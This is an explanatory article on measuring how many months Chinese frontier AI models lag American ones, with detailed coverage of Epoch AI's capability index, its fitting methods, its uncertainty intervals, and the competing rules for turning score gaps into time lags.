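# Estimating how many months Chinese frontier AI models trail American ones

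## What "months behind" means

Analysts often describe the best Chinese AI models as some number of months behind the best American ones. Estimates from 2026 range from under two months to about ten. Estimates for a single model can also vary widely. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 in July, the blogger scaling01 (2026) estimated in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that it was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on one popular scale and 4.4 to 5.3 on another.

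All such estimates start from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks used to score models. Each benchmark covers a narrow kind of work, such as fixing bugs or answering chemistry questions, so several organisations combine many of them into a capability index, which gives each model a single number. A group's frontier on a given date is the best score that any of its models has reached by then. The group can be a country, such as America or China, or a kind of release, such as open-weight or closed. Anyone can download and run the parameters of an open-weight model, while a closed model is available only through its developer's service. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) gives Claude and GPT as examples of closed models.

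The main American developers are OpenAI (which makes the GPT models), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini) and xAI (Grok). Their Chinese rivals include DeepSeek, Alibaba (Qwen), Moonshot AI (Kimi), ByteDance (Doubao) and Z.ai, formerly Zhipu (GLM). The strongest American models are closed and most of the well-known Chinese ones are open-weight, so people tend to treat "Chinese against American" and "open against closed" as the same comparison. The two overlap a lot, but not completely, since Amazon's Ergo is both American and open-weight. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures Ergo's lag alongside that of Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

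The size of the gap matters for policy in Washington. *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) traces how the American lead shrank from three years or more, by some experts' estimates in late 2022, to months and then, after Kimi K3 and a new Alibaba model, seemingly to weeks. The policy decisions affected include how tightly to control access to the best American models and whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models in the US. President Trump's AI Action Plan directed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, to evaluate Chinese frontier models and assess the state of international competition, according to an earlier CAISI evaluation of DeepSeek. Britain's AI Security Institute makes its own estimates, according to NDTV.

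Investors watch the gap because it affects what OpenAI and Anthropic are worth. Both companies are preparing stock market listings whose valuations depend on frontier AI staying scarce, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). A cheap model two months behind threatens those valuations much more than one ten months behind.

### Two rising lines

Model scores can be plotted against release dates, with dates along the bottom, scores up the side and a dot for each model. One line shows the highest American score so far, staying flat until a new model beats it and then jumping to the new score. A second line does the same for Chinese models. Both lines climb in steps because outsiders see progress only when a developer releases something. If China is behind, its line runs below and to the right of the American one. SPAR (2026), a research programme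 in AI safety, publishes a chart of this kind.

The vertical distance between the lines is a score gap, in points. The horizontal distance is a time lag, in months. Here are five invented models, three American (A1 to A3) and two Chinese (C1 and C2), with their scores on an invented test that runs from 0 to 100:

| Model | Country | Release date | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | United States | 1 January | 50 |
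| C1 | China | 1 March | 44 |
| A2 | United States | 1 May | 60 |
| A3 | United States | 1 September | 72 |
| C2 | China | 1 October | 60 |

On 1 October the American line is at 72 and the Chinese line is at 60, so the score gap is 12 points. The lag is the horizontal distance between the two lines at a score of 60. It runs from A2, on 1 May, to C2, on 1 October, so China is five months behind.

The day before, the Chinese line still stood at 44, a level the American line had passed by 1 January at the latest, so the lag was at least about nine months. A single release cut the lag to five months. It then grows by a day every day until a Chinese model scores above 60. By 1 December it is seven months, although neither country has released anything since and the score gap is still 12 points. Any estimate of the lag should therefore state the date it applies to.

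Now suppose that an American model, A4, comes out on 1 December with a score of 85. The score gap grows from 12 points to 25, but the lag stays at seven months because A4 doesn't change when the American line first reached 60. This also happens with real models. Anthropic's Mythos Preview was well ahead of Kimi K3, and scaling01 points out that including it didn't change Kimi K3's measured lag.

The example is simplified in that C2 ties exactly with A2. Real models rarely tie, so analysts need a rule for a Chinese score that falls between two American steps.

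### Looking back and looking ahead

The five months in the example are a backward-looking lag, meaning how long ago the American frontier was at the best Chinese model's current level. People who give "the gap" in months usually mean this. The forward-looking lag is how long after an American model's release a Chinese model will reach its level.

On 1 October, nobody knows A3's forward-looking lag, because no Chinese model has yet scored 72. If a Chinese model, C3, reaches that score on the following 1 March, A3's forward-looking lag will be six months, and so will C3's backward-looking lag on the day it comes out. Once a Chinese model has matched a given score, the two measures agree about that score. SPAR's researchers calculate lags this way after the event, counting the days between each American advance and the Chinese model that matched it.

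On any given day, though, analysts measure the backward-looking lag at the capability level of the best Chinese model and the forward-looking lag at that of the best American one. The forward-looking lag depends on how fast Chinese developers progress from here, so it is a forecast and more uncertain. Officials often need that forecast. An official estimating how long the country has before anyone can download a model as capable as today's best closed one gets only indirect help from knowing that the best Chinese model resembles an American one from last spring.

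### Why a percentage is not a lag

News reports often give the gap as a percentage, and readers can easily take a small percentage to mean a short time. Three such figures circulated widely in 2026: 2.7% for March, 6% for June and about 3% in October.

The March figure comes from the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the yearly survey by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), which describes the gap between the two countries as effectively closed. Its data come from Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one, and the votes are turned into chess-style ratings. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points and the best Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464. The 39-point difference is 2.7% of the Chinese model's score and 2.6% of the American one's, so Stanford seems to have divided by the lower score. But the same chapter gives the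 best closed model's 49-point lead over the best open-weight one as 3.3% in one place, which is the result of dividing by the higher score, and as 3.4% in another, which is the result of dividing by the lower.

That is a quibble. The serious trouble is that a percentage of a chess-style rating has no meaning to begin with. In the standard formula for such ratings, the chance that voters prefer the higher-rated of two models is

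P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

where d is the difference between their ratings. For d = 39 this gives about 56%, a modest but real preference. Only the difference enters the formula. Subtract 1,000 from every rating on the site and every prediction stays the same, yet the American lead rises from 2.7% to 8.4%. Someone had to choose where the scale starts, and the percentage mostly reflects that choice. On the scale that CAISI (2026) used in its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro two months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and the DeepSeek model 800. That would be a gap of 37% or 58%, depending on which score you divide by.

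The other two figures both come from Bloomberg Intelligence, the research arm of the financial news company. It put the gap at 6% in June, down from 9% in May and from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous twelve months, according to The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*. The "around 3 percent" in China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) is Bloomberg Intelligence's next reading, which followed DeepSeek's release of V4.1 Flash in September. China Daily attributes it correctly, but a reader who sees the number quoted elsewhere could easily count it as separate evidence.

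观察者网's *最新报告：美国对华AI领先优势降至3%，历史最低* (2026), a Chinese-language account of the October report, gives the scores from LiveBench, a collection of questions and puzzles with a top mark of 100. DeepSeek's model scored 81.1 and the best Anthropic model 83.4, a difference of 2.3 points, or 2.8% of either score. The June figure probably comes from LiveBench too, since the October report repeats the 9% for May as part of the same series.

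Stanford's 2.7% and Bloomberg Intelligence's 2.8% measure different things, and their closeness is a coincidence. Bloomberg Intelligence's figure is easier to interpret because it comes from LiveBench, where zero means no marks. DeepSeek's model earned about 97% of the marks that Anthropic's, the best American model, earned. But you could equally compare the marks they lost. DeepSeek's lost 18.9 and Anthropic's lost 16.6, so DeepSeek's lost 14% more.

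Scores also bunch together as they approach a test's maximum. If the American record on a test goes 40, 60, 75, 85, 91 at six-month intervals, and Chinese models match each score exactly six months later, the gap as a share of the American score falls from 33% to 20%, 12% and then 7%. Every six months, a newspaper could accurately report that the gap was the smallest yet, even though the lag was still six months.

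Bloomberg Intelligence's series fell from 15% early in 2026 to about 3% in the autumn. Some of that fall is probably real catching up, since V4.1 Flash came sixth on LiveBench, the highest place for a Chinese model since DeepSeek's R1 in early 2025. But we can't tell from the percentages alone how much of it is. Robert Lea, the analyst who wrote the report, cautioned that such rankings change.

Even on a scale without these defects, the number of months a given gap in points represents depends on how fast the frontier is moving. In Stanford's figures, the best American score on Arena rose 83 points, from 1,322 in early 2023 to 1,405 in February 2025, or about 3.5 points a month. Over the next thirteen months it rose 98 points, or about 7.5 a month. The 39-point gap between the two countries therefore equals roughly eleven months of American progress at the slower rate and five at the faster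 one.

Those are averages, and the steps are very uneven. To convert points into months accurately, you need a dated list of American scores on the same scale. The research group Epoch AI keeps one for its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks and gives OpenAI's GPT-5 a score of 150. GPT-5 set the record on 7 August 2025, and GPT-5 Pro raised it to only 150.29 on 7 October. Google's Gemini 3 Pro then reached 153.06 on 18 November, and GPT-5.2 Pro reached 155.07 on 11 December.

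On that record, a hypothetical Chinese model that matched GPT-5 on 7 October would be 0.2% behind the American frontier, with a lag of two months. One that matched Gemini 3 Pro on 11 December would be 1.3% behind, more than six times as much, but its lag would be only 23 days.

According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have trailed the closed frontier by an average of 8 points and four months since January 2026. Epoch AI compares the 8 points to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which took OpenAI more than eight months to close.

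## How Epoch AI merges many benchmarks into one score

The best models tend to come close to full marks on a benchmark within one to three years, according to Epoch AI, and testers then move on to harder ones. Few people run a 2023 model on a 2026 benchmark, where it would score about zero, or a 2026 model on a 2023 benchmark. A table of every model's score on every benchmark would therefore be mostly blank.

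A model's raw score on one benchmark can't stand in for a missing score on another, because benchmarks differ in difficulty. GPT-5 mini, run at its medium setting, scored 78% on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition-style mathematics problems, and 19% on FrontierMath, a much harder set. If those scores were attributed to two different models, the first would seem far better, even though the same model earned both.

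*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) proposed a way to put all the models and tests on one scale, and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) grew out of it. Google DeepMind funded the paper and some of its staff co-wrote it, which matters because the index ranks Google's own models. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index belongs to Epoch AI alone.

### The formula

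The method comes from item response theory (IRT), which researchers in educational testing developed to compare students who had sat different exams. It estimates the students' ability and the questions' difficulty together. Ho and colleagues put AI models in the place of students and whole benchmarks in the place of questions. The expected score of model m on benchmark b is

score(m, b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_b (C_m − D_b))).

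C_m is the model's capability, which Epoch AI publishes as its ECI. D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, in the same units. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The curve has the same shape as the one used for chess-style ratings, with the benchmark in place of the opponent.

The slope, α_b, sets how quickly scores climb as capability passes the difficulty. It reflects how varied the tasks are. If they are all about equally hard, models go from failing nearly everything to passing nearly everything over a short stretch of the scale, and the slope is steep. A mixture of easy and hard tasks gives a gentle one. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, and different slopes:

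| Expected score | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Model at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Model at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Model at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |

Raising a benchmark score from 20% to 80% takes about 2.77/α points of capability, which is 35 points on WeirdML and 13 on ARC-AGI. A gain of ten percentage points therefore means much more progress on WeirdML than on ARC-AGI, at least in the middle of the range.

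### Why very easy and very hard tests say little

Take two invented models, P with an ECI of 152 and Q with an ECI of 160, and three invented benchmarks, each with a slope of 0.2. For P on the benchmark of difficulty 156, the exponent works out from 0.2 × (152 − 156) = −0.8, and 1 / (1 + e^0.8) is 31%. The rest follow in the same way:

| Benchmark | Difficulty | P scores | Q scores | Difference |
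|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 130 | 98.8% | 99.8% | 1.0 points |
| Hard | 156 | 31% | 69% | 38 points |
| Far too hard | 180 | 0.4% | 1.8% | 1.4 points |

The two models are equally far apart in every row. Only the hard benchmark shows it.

An analyst has to run the formula backwards, from scores to capability. On the easy benchmark, a score of 98% implies an ECI of 149.5 and a score of 99% implies 153.0. If the test has 200 questions, that 3.5-point difference comes from just two questions, which a faulty answer key or lucky guesses could easily account for. On the hard benchmark, going from 50% to 51% changes the implied ECI by only 0.2.

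One extra point of capability raises the score by α × p × (1 − p), where p is the current score as a fraction. When the slope α is 0.2, that is 5 percentage points for a model at 50% and 0.2 percentage points for a model at 99%. People call the flat parts of the curve ceiling and floor effects. Ho and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's o1 and o3, which would both do almost perfectly on WinoGrande, a 2019 test of everyday reasoning, although o3 is clearly the better model.

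### Fitting every score at once

Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairs. They used these scores to estimate the capabilities, difficulties and slopes in the formula, so they didn't have to decide in advance that FrontierMath is harder than WinoGrande. A computer searched for the values that minimized the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a mild penalty on extreme values.

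Epoch can put different benchmarks on one scale because some models have taken more than one of them. Suppose a 2023 model has taken an old test and an intermediate one, and a 2025 model has taken the intermediate one and a new one. Their scores on the intermediate test show how far the 2025 model is above the 2023 model. The 2025 model's score on the new test then shows how hard that test is, which places it on the same scale as the 2023 model, even though the 2023 model never took it. Hundreds of models and dozens of tests form many such chains, and Epoch fits the scale to all of them at once, as closely as possible.

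Models with few results make the merged score less reliable. Ho and colleagues dropped any model with three scores or fewer. Epoch AI now requires at least four scores between 10% and 90%, which excludes models whose scores all fall on the flat parts of the curve.

Two things remain arbitrary: where the scale starts, as with chess-style ratings, and how big a point is. Double every capability and difficulty and halve every slope, and all the predictions stay the same. Epoch AI settles both by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 and GPT-5 150. In the paper's own units those two models stand at 1.81 and 2.65, so the conversion is

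ECI = 130 + 20 × (C − 1.81) / 0.84.

OpenAI's o3 scores 2.51 in the paper, which converts to 146.7. Epoch AI listed it at 146.8 in a data set that ran to December 2025.

Epoch AI also adjusts the raw scores before merging them. On multiple-choice tests, it rescales them so that random guessing counts as zero. When it knows that some answers in a benchmark's key are wrong, it rescales the scores so that the highest achievable score counts as 100%. In the original version of FrontierMath's first three tiers, 43% of the answers in the key were wrong, so a raw score of 40% becomes 70%. If testers have run a model at several levels of effort, Epoch AI uses the best result on each benchmark.

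### The Bayesian version

By mid-November 2026, Epoch AI had replaced the least-squares fit with a Bayesian one, keeping the same formula. Barry (2026) explains in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that Epoch AI made the change to get better-justified estimates of uncertainty and direct comparisons between models.

A Bayesian fit gives a distribution of plausible values for each unknown, rather than the single best value that least squares gives. The ECI that Epoch AI publishes is the average of that distribution. The fit starts from flat assumptions about capability and difficulty. It uses only the scores, not release dates, developers, countries or computing power, so the procedure does not force a steady trend or a gap between nations.

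Each benchmark now also has its own noise level, σ_b, which the fit learns from the data. Real scores scatter around the expected score μ with a standard deviation of

2σ_b √(μ(1 − μ)).

If σ_b is 0.1, a typical score is within about 10 percentage points of an expected 50% and within about 2 of an expected 99%. Easy tests are still worse at distinguishing models, even though their scores are less noisy. Between 50% and 99%, the noise shrinks fivefold, but the effect of a given difference in capability on the score shrinks about twenty-five-fold.

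Epoch AI counts any score above 99.9% as 99.9%, because in the formula only an infinitely capable model would get 100%. The choice of cut-off can matter. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.2, a score of 99.9% implies a capability 34.5 points above the benchmark's difficulty, while 99% implies 23 points. A model's results on other benchmarks reduce the effect, but Tim H (2026) argues in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that they don't eliminate it.

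### Fourteen points a year

Because all the models are on one scale, the frontier's speed can be measured as the slope of a line. Using data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the 13 models that had set a record since the arrival of reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before they answer. These 13 run from o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, and the line rises by 14 ECI points a year. The rate was 6 points a year for the non-reasoning models that held the record between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5.

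Fourteen points a year is a little under 1.2 points a month, so the 3.5 points between 98% and 99% on the easy benchmark above equal three months of progress.

The frontier may have sped up again since. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 174 in November. Epoch AI's September trend line predicted about 168 for that week, with a 90% range of 164 to 174 for the next record. One model at the top of that range isn't enough to show that the trend has changed, and the switch to a new fitting method may also have shifted the scale slightly.

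### Checking the index against other evidence

Ho and colleagues tested whether the index could predict something outside the benchmarks that went into it. They used data from METR, a research organisation that measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a human takes to do the tasks that the model can complete at a given success rate. Using about 60% of the models that METR had tested, they fitted a line relating capability to the logarithm of the time horizon, then checked it on the others. The R-squared, which is 1 for perfect predictions, was 0.85.

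GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, had an R-squared of 0.75 with METR's data. The median for the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. Six benchmarks had a higher R-squared than the index, including FrontierMath at 0.97, but each had at most 13 models in common with METR's data, about half as many as the index had, and a high R-squared is much easier to get with few points.

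LiveBench, the source of Bloomberg Intelligence's 3% gap, and the coding test SWE-bench Verified both had a negative R-squared, which means their predictions were less accurate than guessing the average horizon for every model.

This is decent evidence that the index measures something real, though mostly for software work, which makes up most of METR's tasks. The same check would be less independent today, because Epoch AI has since made METR's time horizons one of the index's inputs. The relationship still helps in interpreting the scale. When the index was launched, a gain of 5 ECI points went with roughly a doubling of the time horizon, according to Epoch AI's *FAQ*.

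Ho and colleagues also tested the fit by removing a random subset of the benchmarks and refitting, a hundred times. The frontier's median pace was equivalent to 13 ECI points a year, and 95% of the results fell between about 10 and 15. Replacing the S-shaped curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% made almost no difference to how well the formula predicted scores. So the overall pace doesn't depend on any particular test or on the exact shape of the curve, but the same can't be said of an individual model's position.

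### How uncertain a model's score is

Epoch AI gives a 90% interval for every score except those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, which are fixed by definition. Each interval therefore describes a model's position relative to those two. In the Bayesian version, the interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the distribution for the model's score. The intervals in the September data came from an older technique, the bootstrap, in which Epoch AI refitted the index on 500 random resamples of the data and measured how much each model's score changed.

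Here are some of the September intervals from Epoch AI:

| Model | ECI | 90% interval | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 143.8 | 140.5 to 157.8 | 17.3 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 146.0 | 138.5 to 147.9 | 9.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 154.7 to 159.7 | 5.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 149.2 | 147.5 to 151.2 | 3.8 |
| Claude Fable 5 (American) | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 | 6.4 |

The interval for Qwen3-Max, which Alibaba released in September 2025, runs from below o1, from December 2024, to above every American model released before March 2026. An interval that wide gives almost no information about how capable the model is. It is probably so wide because few testers had run the model, so a resample that dropped one or two results could change the estimate a lot. MiniMax-M2.7, from the Chinese company MiniMax, probably has a milder form of the same problem.

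The leading Chinese models have much narrower intervals. Kimi K3's is narrower than Claude Fable 5's, because few benchmarks are hard enough to measure a model at the very top precisely, and uncertainty about the size of a point grows with distance from the two anchors. Even so, five points is about four months of progress at the average pace, so Kimi K3's score is not precise enough to justify giving its lag to a decimal place.

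Checking whether two models' intervals overlap is not enough to compare them, because some of the uncertainty is common to both. The intervals for Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5 overlap by less than half a point, but if FrontierMath is easier than estimated, both scores would fall. Each draw from the Bayesian fit contains a score for every model, so an analyst can count the share of draws in which one model scores higher than the other. This is the direct comparison that Barry mentions.

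### One number for many abilities

The formula assumes that each model has a single overall capability. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this is false and say they chose it for simplicity. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than the formula predicted, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which tests how well models can identify where a photograph was taken, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse.

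Ho and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of nearly the same data, in which Greg Burnham found that two dimensions account for most of the variation in scores. One is roughly what the ECI measures. Burnham named the other "Claudiness", and models that score high on it are strong at coding but weak at vision and mathematics.

Epoch AI now publishes separate indices for some fields, including mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, and they can rank the same models differently. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 166 overall, 170 for mathematics and 164 for software. Claude Fable 5.1 had 164 overall but 167 for software. So which model marks the American frontier can depend on the index used.

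Still, the formula predicts scores fairly well from a single number per model, with an average R-squared of 0.81 for benchmarks with more than 40 scores. Epoch AI compares the index to an IQ test, which also reduces many abilities to one number, and warns that a highly specialised model may get a low score even if it is very capable in its field.

### Which tests get in

Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 tests and 264 models, up from 38 tests in the paper. Epoch AI runs 13 of the tests itself, takes 32 from outside leaderboards and relies on developers' own reports for 14, mostly older ones. It looks for benchmarks that are varied, economically valuable, widely used and not yet saturated. But it can only choose from existing tests that have results for enough models, and according to the paper, its own selection probably leaned towards mathematics and reasoning.

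Nobody sets the weights by hand, but they aren't quite neutral, because an ability counts for more if more people have written tests of it. Ho and colleagues give the extreme case, in which splitting one benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty gives it about double the weight, even though no model has answered any extra questions. Epoch AI guards against the most obvious duplicates. When a model has results on both the old and new versions of FrontierMath, only the new ones count. But several coding tests all count separately, so a developer that concentrates on coding improves its results on each of them. The fit treats those improvements as independent evidence, which probably also makes the intervals too narrow.

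In *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Epoch AI said it planned to let users who disagreed with its selection of benchmarks choose their own subset.

Developers could also skew the index by publishing only their best results. Epoch AI replies that it and the independent leaderboards publish results whatever the outcome, which reduces the effect. It has less of an answer to developers training with particular benchmarks in mind. It says there is some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more aggressively, so the gap between open and closed models could be larger than the index shows.

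Ho and colleagues had looked for this kind of inflation. They split benchmarks from 2024 onwards into those on which at least one of eight big developers had reported a result and those on which none had. Models' estimated capability was about 3 ECI points higher on the reported benchmarks, a difference small enough to be chance. But the test pooled all developers, American, Chinese and European, so it could easily have missed inflation confined to a few of them, which is the kind that matters for the gap between two countries.

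### Scores that change afterwards

Because Epoch AI fits everything together, a new result for one model can shift the difficulty of a benchmark and with it the scores of other models. Epoch AI says that values "may shift slightly even for models whose data have not changed". Slightly is fair for most models, but the gap between two countries is a difference between two scores, and both can move. The data set that ended in December 2025 and the one from September 2026 have these models in common:

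| Model | Earlier ECI | September 2026 ECI |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 154.0 | 153.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 152.0 | 153.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 144.6 | 146.5 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 145.1 | 146.1 |
| Qwen3-Max | 145.3 | 143.8 |

Qwen3-Max was narrowly the best Chinese model of 2025 in Epoch AI's earlier data, but DeepSeek-V3.2 is the best in the later data. Refitting alone cut the gap between Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 from 9.4 points to 6.6, a difference of more than two months at 14 points a year. A lag published in January is therefore comparable with one published in September only if the older scores come from the same fit as the newer ones.

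## How a difference in scores becomes a number of months

Epoch AI uses its index to estimate how far Chinese models trail American ones. In its data up to December 2025, American developers had made every record-setting model since 2023. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months over that period, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14.

### Epoch AI's rule

The procedure has four steps:

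1. For each country, list the models that had the country's highest ECI when they came out.
2. Drop the first model on each list, Meta's LLaMA-65B for the United States and Baichuan1-7B for China. The data start in January 2023, so these two were probably not at the real frontier of their day.
3. For each day, take the score of the best Chinese model released so far.
4. Find the last time the leading American model was no better than that, counting scores within one point of each other as equal. The lag is the time since then.

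The one-point allowance favours China, because an American model can score up to a point higher and still count as equal. At the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year, a point equals a little under a month, but the allowance can change the estimated lag by far more. DeepSeek-V2, released on 7 May 2024, scored 125.54 to GPT-4's 125.76. Epoch AI counts this as China passing GPT-4, 14 months after OpenAI released it. Without the allowance, the first Chinese model past GPT-4 would be Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, on 19 September 2024, and the maximum lag would be 18 months.

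### The lag on 1 January 2026

What follows is the author's own calculation from Epoch AI's scores. On 1 January 2026 the best Chinese model was Qwen3-Max, with 145.28. These were the American records around that level:

| Model | Release date | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 144.03 |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 146.76 |
| o3-pro | 10 June 2025 | 148.75 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 150.00 |

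With the one-point allowance, Qwen3-Max counts as equal to any model scoring up to 146.28. That includes Gemini 2.5 Pro but not o3, so o3 was the first American model to count as better than Qwen3-Max. It came out on 16 April 2025, which puts the lag on 1 January 2026 at 260 days, or about 8.5 months.

If the allowance is 1.5 points instead of 1, the limit rises to 146.78, which is 0.02 above o3's score. The lag is then measured from the release of o3-pro on 10 June, and it comes to 6.7 months. The extra half point represents about two weeks of average progress, but it shortens the estimated lag by almost two months. There is no obvious reason to prefer one allowance to the other.

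The refitted scores from September 2026 also change the estimate. The best Chinese model on 1 January was DeepSeek-V3.2, with 146.47, so the limit is 147.47. This time o3 is below the limit, and o3-pro, with 147.51, is above it by 0.04. The lag is again 6.7 months, now with the original allowance. If o3-pro had scored 0.04 points lower, the lag would have been counted from GPT-5 and would have been 4.8 months.

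These differences are tiny compared with the uncertainty in the scores. The 90% interval for Qwen3-Max in the earlier data ran from 139.81 to 153.20. The lower end hardly matters, because another Alibaba model, Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking, scored 145.26 and would have given the same lag of 8.5 months. At the upper end, Qwen3-Max would have counted as equal to Gemini 3 Pro, which had the highest American score of 2025, and the lag would have been zero.

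Five Chinese models were within 0.7 points of each other in those data. When several models are that close, the highest scorer probably had some luck on its tests. A country's best score therefore tends to overestimate its frontier, and does so by more when the country has many models of nearly equal strength.

The estimated lag can also depend on which date counts as a model's release. Epoch AI uses April 2025 for o3, but its table also gives a publication date of 20 December 2024. Counting from the December date would make the lag on 1 January 2026 more than 12 months.

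### When the clock starts

The top American score can go unbeaten for months, so an analyst has to decide whether to count a Chinese model's lag from when an American model first reached the same score or from when a later American model beat it. In the invented example earlier, C2 came out on 1 October and tied with A2, which had come out on 1 May. Counting from A2's release gave a lag of five months. Under Epoch AI's rule as written, the lag would be one month, because A2 was still the best American model until A3 came out on 1 September.

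The two answers differ by how long the matched American model held the record. GPT-4 held it for about a year. The second-longest lead, o1's, lasted a little over three months, according to Epoch AI. So for Chinese models that have surpassed GPT-4, the choice of starting point changes the estimate by roughly three months at most.

It isn't clear which starting point the published range of 4 to 14 months uses. DeepSeek-R1 came out on 20 January 2025 with a score of 139.33, between o1-mini (136.44, September 2024) and o1 (142.28, 17 December 2024). The rule as written counts from o1's release and puts R1 34 days behind, far below the reported minimum of four months. Counting from o1-mini's release gives 4.3 months, which is close to that minimum. But the same method would put China 18 months behind in September 2024, well above the reported maximum, because DeepSeek-V2 was still its best model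 and GPT-4 was the best American model it had matched. The actual calculation probably differs in some detail from the published description, so the average of seven months is best treated as approximate.

### Falling at each release, growing in between

In 2026, as in the invented example, the lag grew each day between Chinese releases and usually fell when a new model came out. The table below lists each model that took the Chinese record in 2026, with the lag in months. The author calculated these lags too, by applying the rule as written to Epoch AI's September 2026 scores.

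| Model | Release date | ECI | Lag the day before | Lag on release day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 27 January | 148.2 | 7.6 | 5.7 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 31 March | 149.4 | 7.7 | 4.4 |
| GLM-5.1 | 7 April | 150.9 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 20 April | 151.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 19 May | 153.6 | 5.9 | 5.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July | 157.3 | 7.1 | 4.4 |

How much a new model cuts the lag has little to do with how far it beats the previous Chinese record. Qwen 3.6 Plus beat the record by 1.2 points and cut the lag by more than three months. GLM-5.1 then beat Qwen 3.6 Plus by 1.5 points but didn't cut the lag at all.

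This happened because the best American score barely rose after GPT-5 in August 2025 until Gemini 3 Pro in November. With the allowance, Kimi K2.5 fell just short of GPT-5, while Qwen 3.6 Plus counted as equal to both GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro. That small improvement moved China past more than three months of American releases. GLM-5.1 scored in the same gap below Gemini 3 Pro as Qwen 3.6 Plus.

The lag in 2026 therefore depends on which days are counted. It averaged 6.0 months over every day from 1 January to 1 September and 4.9 months over the six release days in the table, and it was 5.9 months on 1 September. People mostly write about the gap just after a strong Chinese model comes out, when the lag is lowest, so the figures they cite are probably about a month below the typical lag.

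### Other ways to convert

Epoch AI's rule is one of several in use. Applied to Kimi K3 with the September scores, they give these results (again the author's calculations):

| Method | American date | Lag on 16 July | Lag on 1 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest American record below (GPT-5.3 Codex, 156.22) | 5 February | 5.3 months | 6.8 months |
| Nearest American record above (GPT-5.4 Pro, 158.55) | 5 March | 4.4 months | 5.9 months |
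| Interpolation between the two | 18 February | 4.9 months | 6.4 months |
| American trend line | 10 February | 5.1 months | 6.7 months |
| Score gap divided by yearly growth | none | 4.4 months | 4.4 months |

An analyst can measure the lag from the nearest American record, either just above or just below the Chinese model's score. The record above gives a shorter lag because it came out later. For Kimi K3, it also gives the same result as Epoch AI's rule. scaling01 reports both lags, the shorter as an underestimate and the longer as an overestimate, which gives the range of 4.4 to 5.3 months mentioned earlier for Kimi K3.

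This method requires no assumptions about what happened between the two American releases, and small changes in scores usually don't affect its result. scaling01 used a preliminary score of 155.53 for Kimi K3. By September that score had risen to 157.33, but the American scores had risen too (Claude Fable 5 went from about 160 to 162.5), and the same two OpenAI models still bracketed Kimi K3. But when a refit moves a Chinese model past an American one, the estimated lag jumps, as it did for 1 January.

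The width of the bracket also depends on how often American developers release record-setting models. In 2026 the leading developers were setting records every month or two. In early 2024, the bracket for a Chinese model scoring just below GPT-4 Turbo would have been short, because the next record down, Claude 3 Opus, was only slightly older, but a model scoring just below Claude 3 Opus would have had a bracket about a year wide.

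**Interpolation.** If the American record went from score s₁ on date t₁ to s₂ on date t₂, a Chinese score S in between corresponds to the date

t = t₁ + (t₂ − t₁) × (S − s₁) / (s₂ − s₁).

Kimi K3 scored 1.11 points above GPT-5.3 Codex, and the two OpenAI models were 2.33 points apart, so Kimi K3 was 48% of the way between them. The same share of the 28 days between their releases is 13 days, which gives an interpolated date of 18 February. From the preliminary scores, scaling01 got an interpolated lag of 5.27 months. That was almost the top of the bracket, because those scores put Kimi K3 nearly level with GPT-5.3 Codex.

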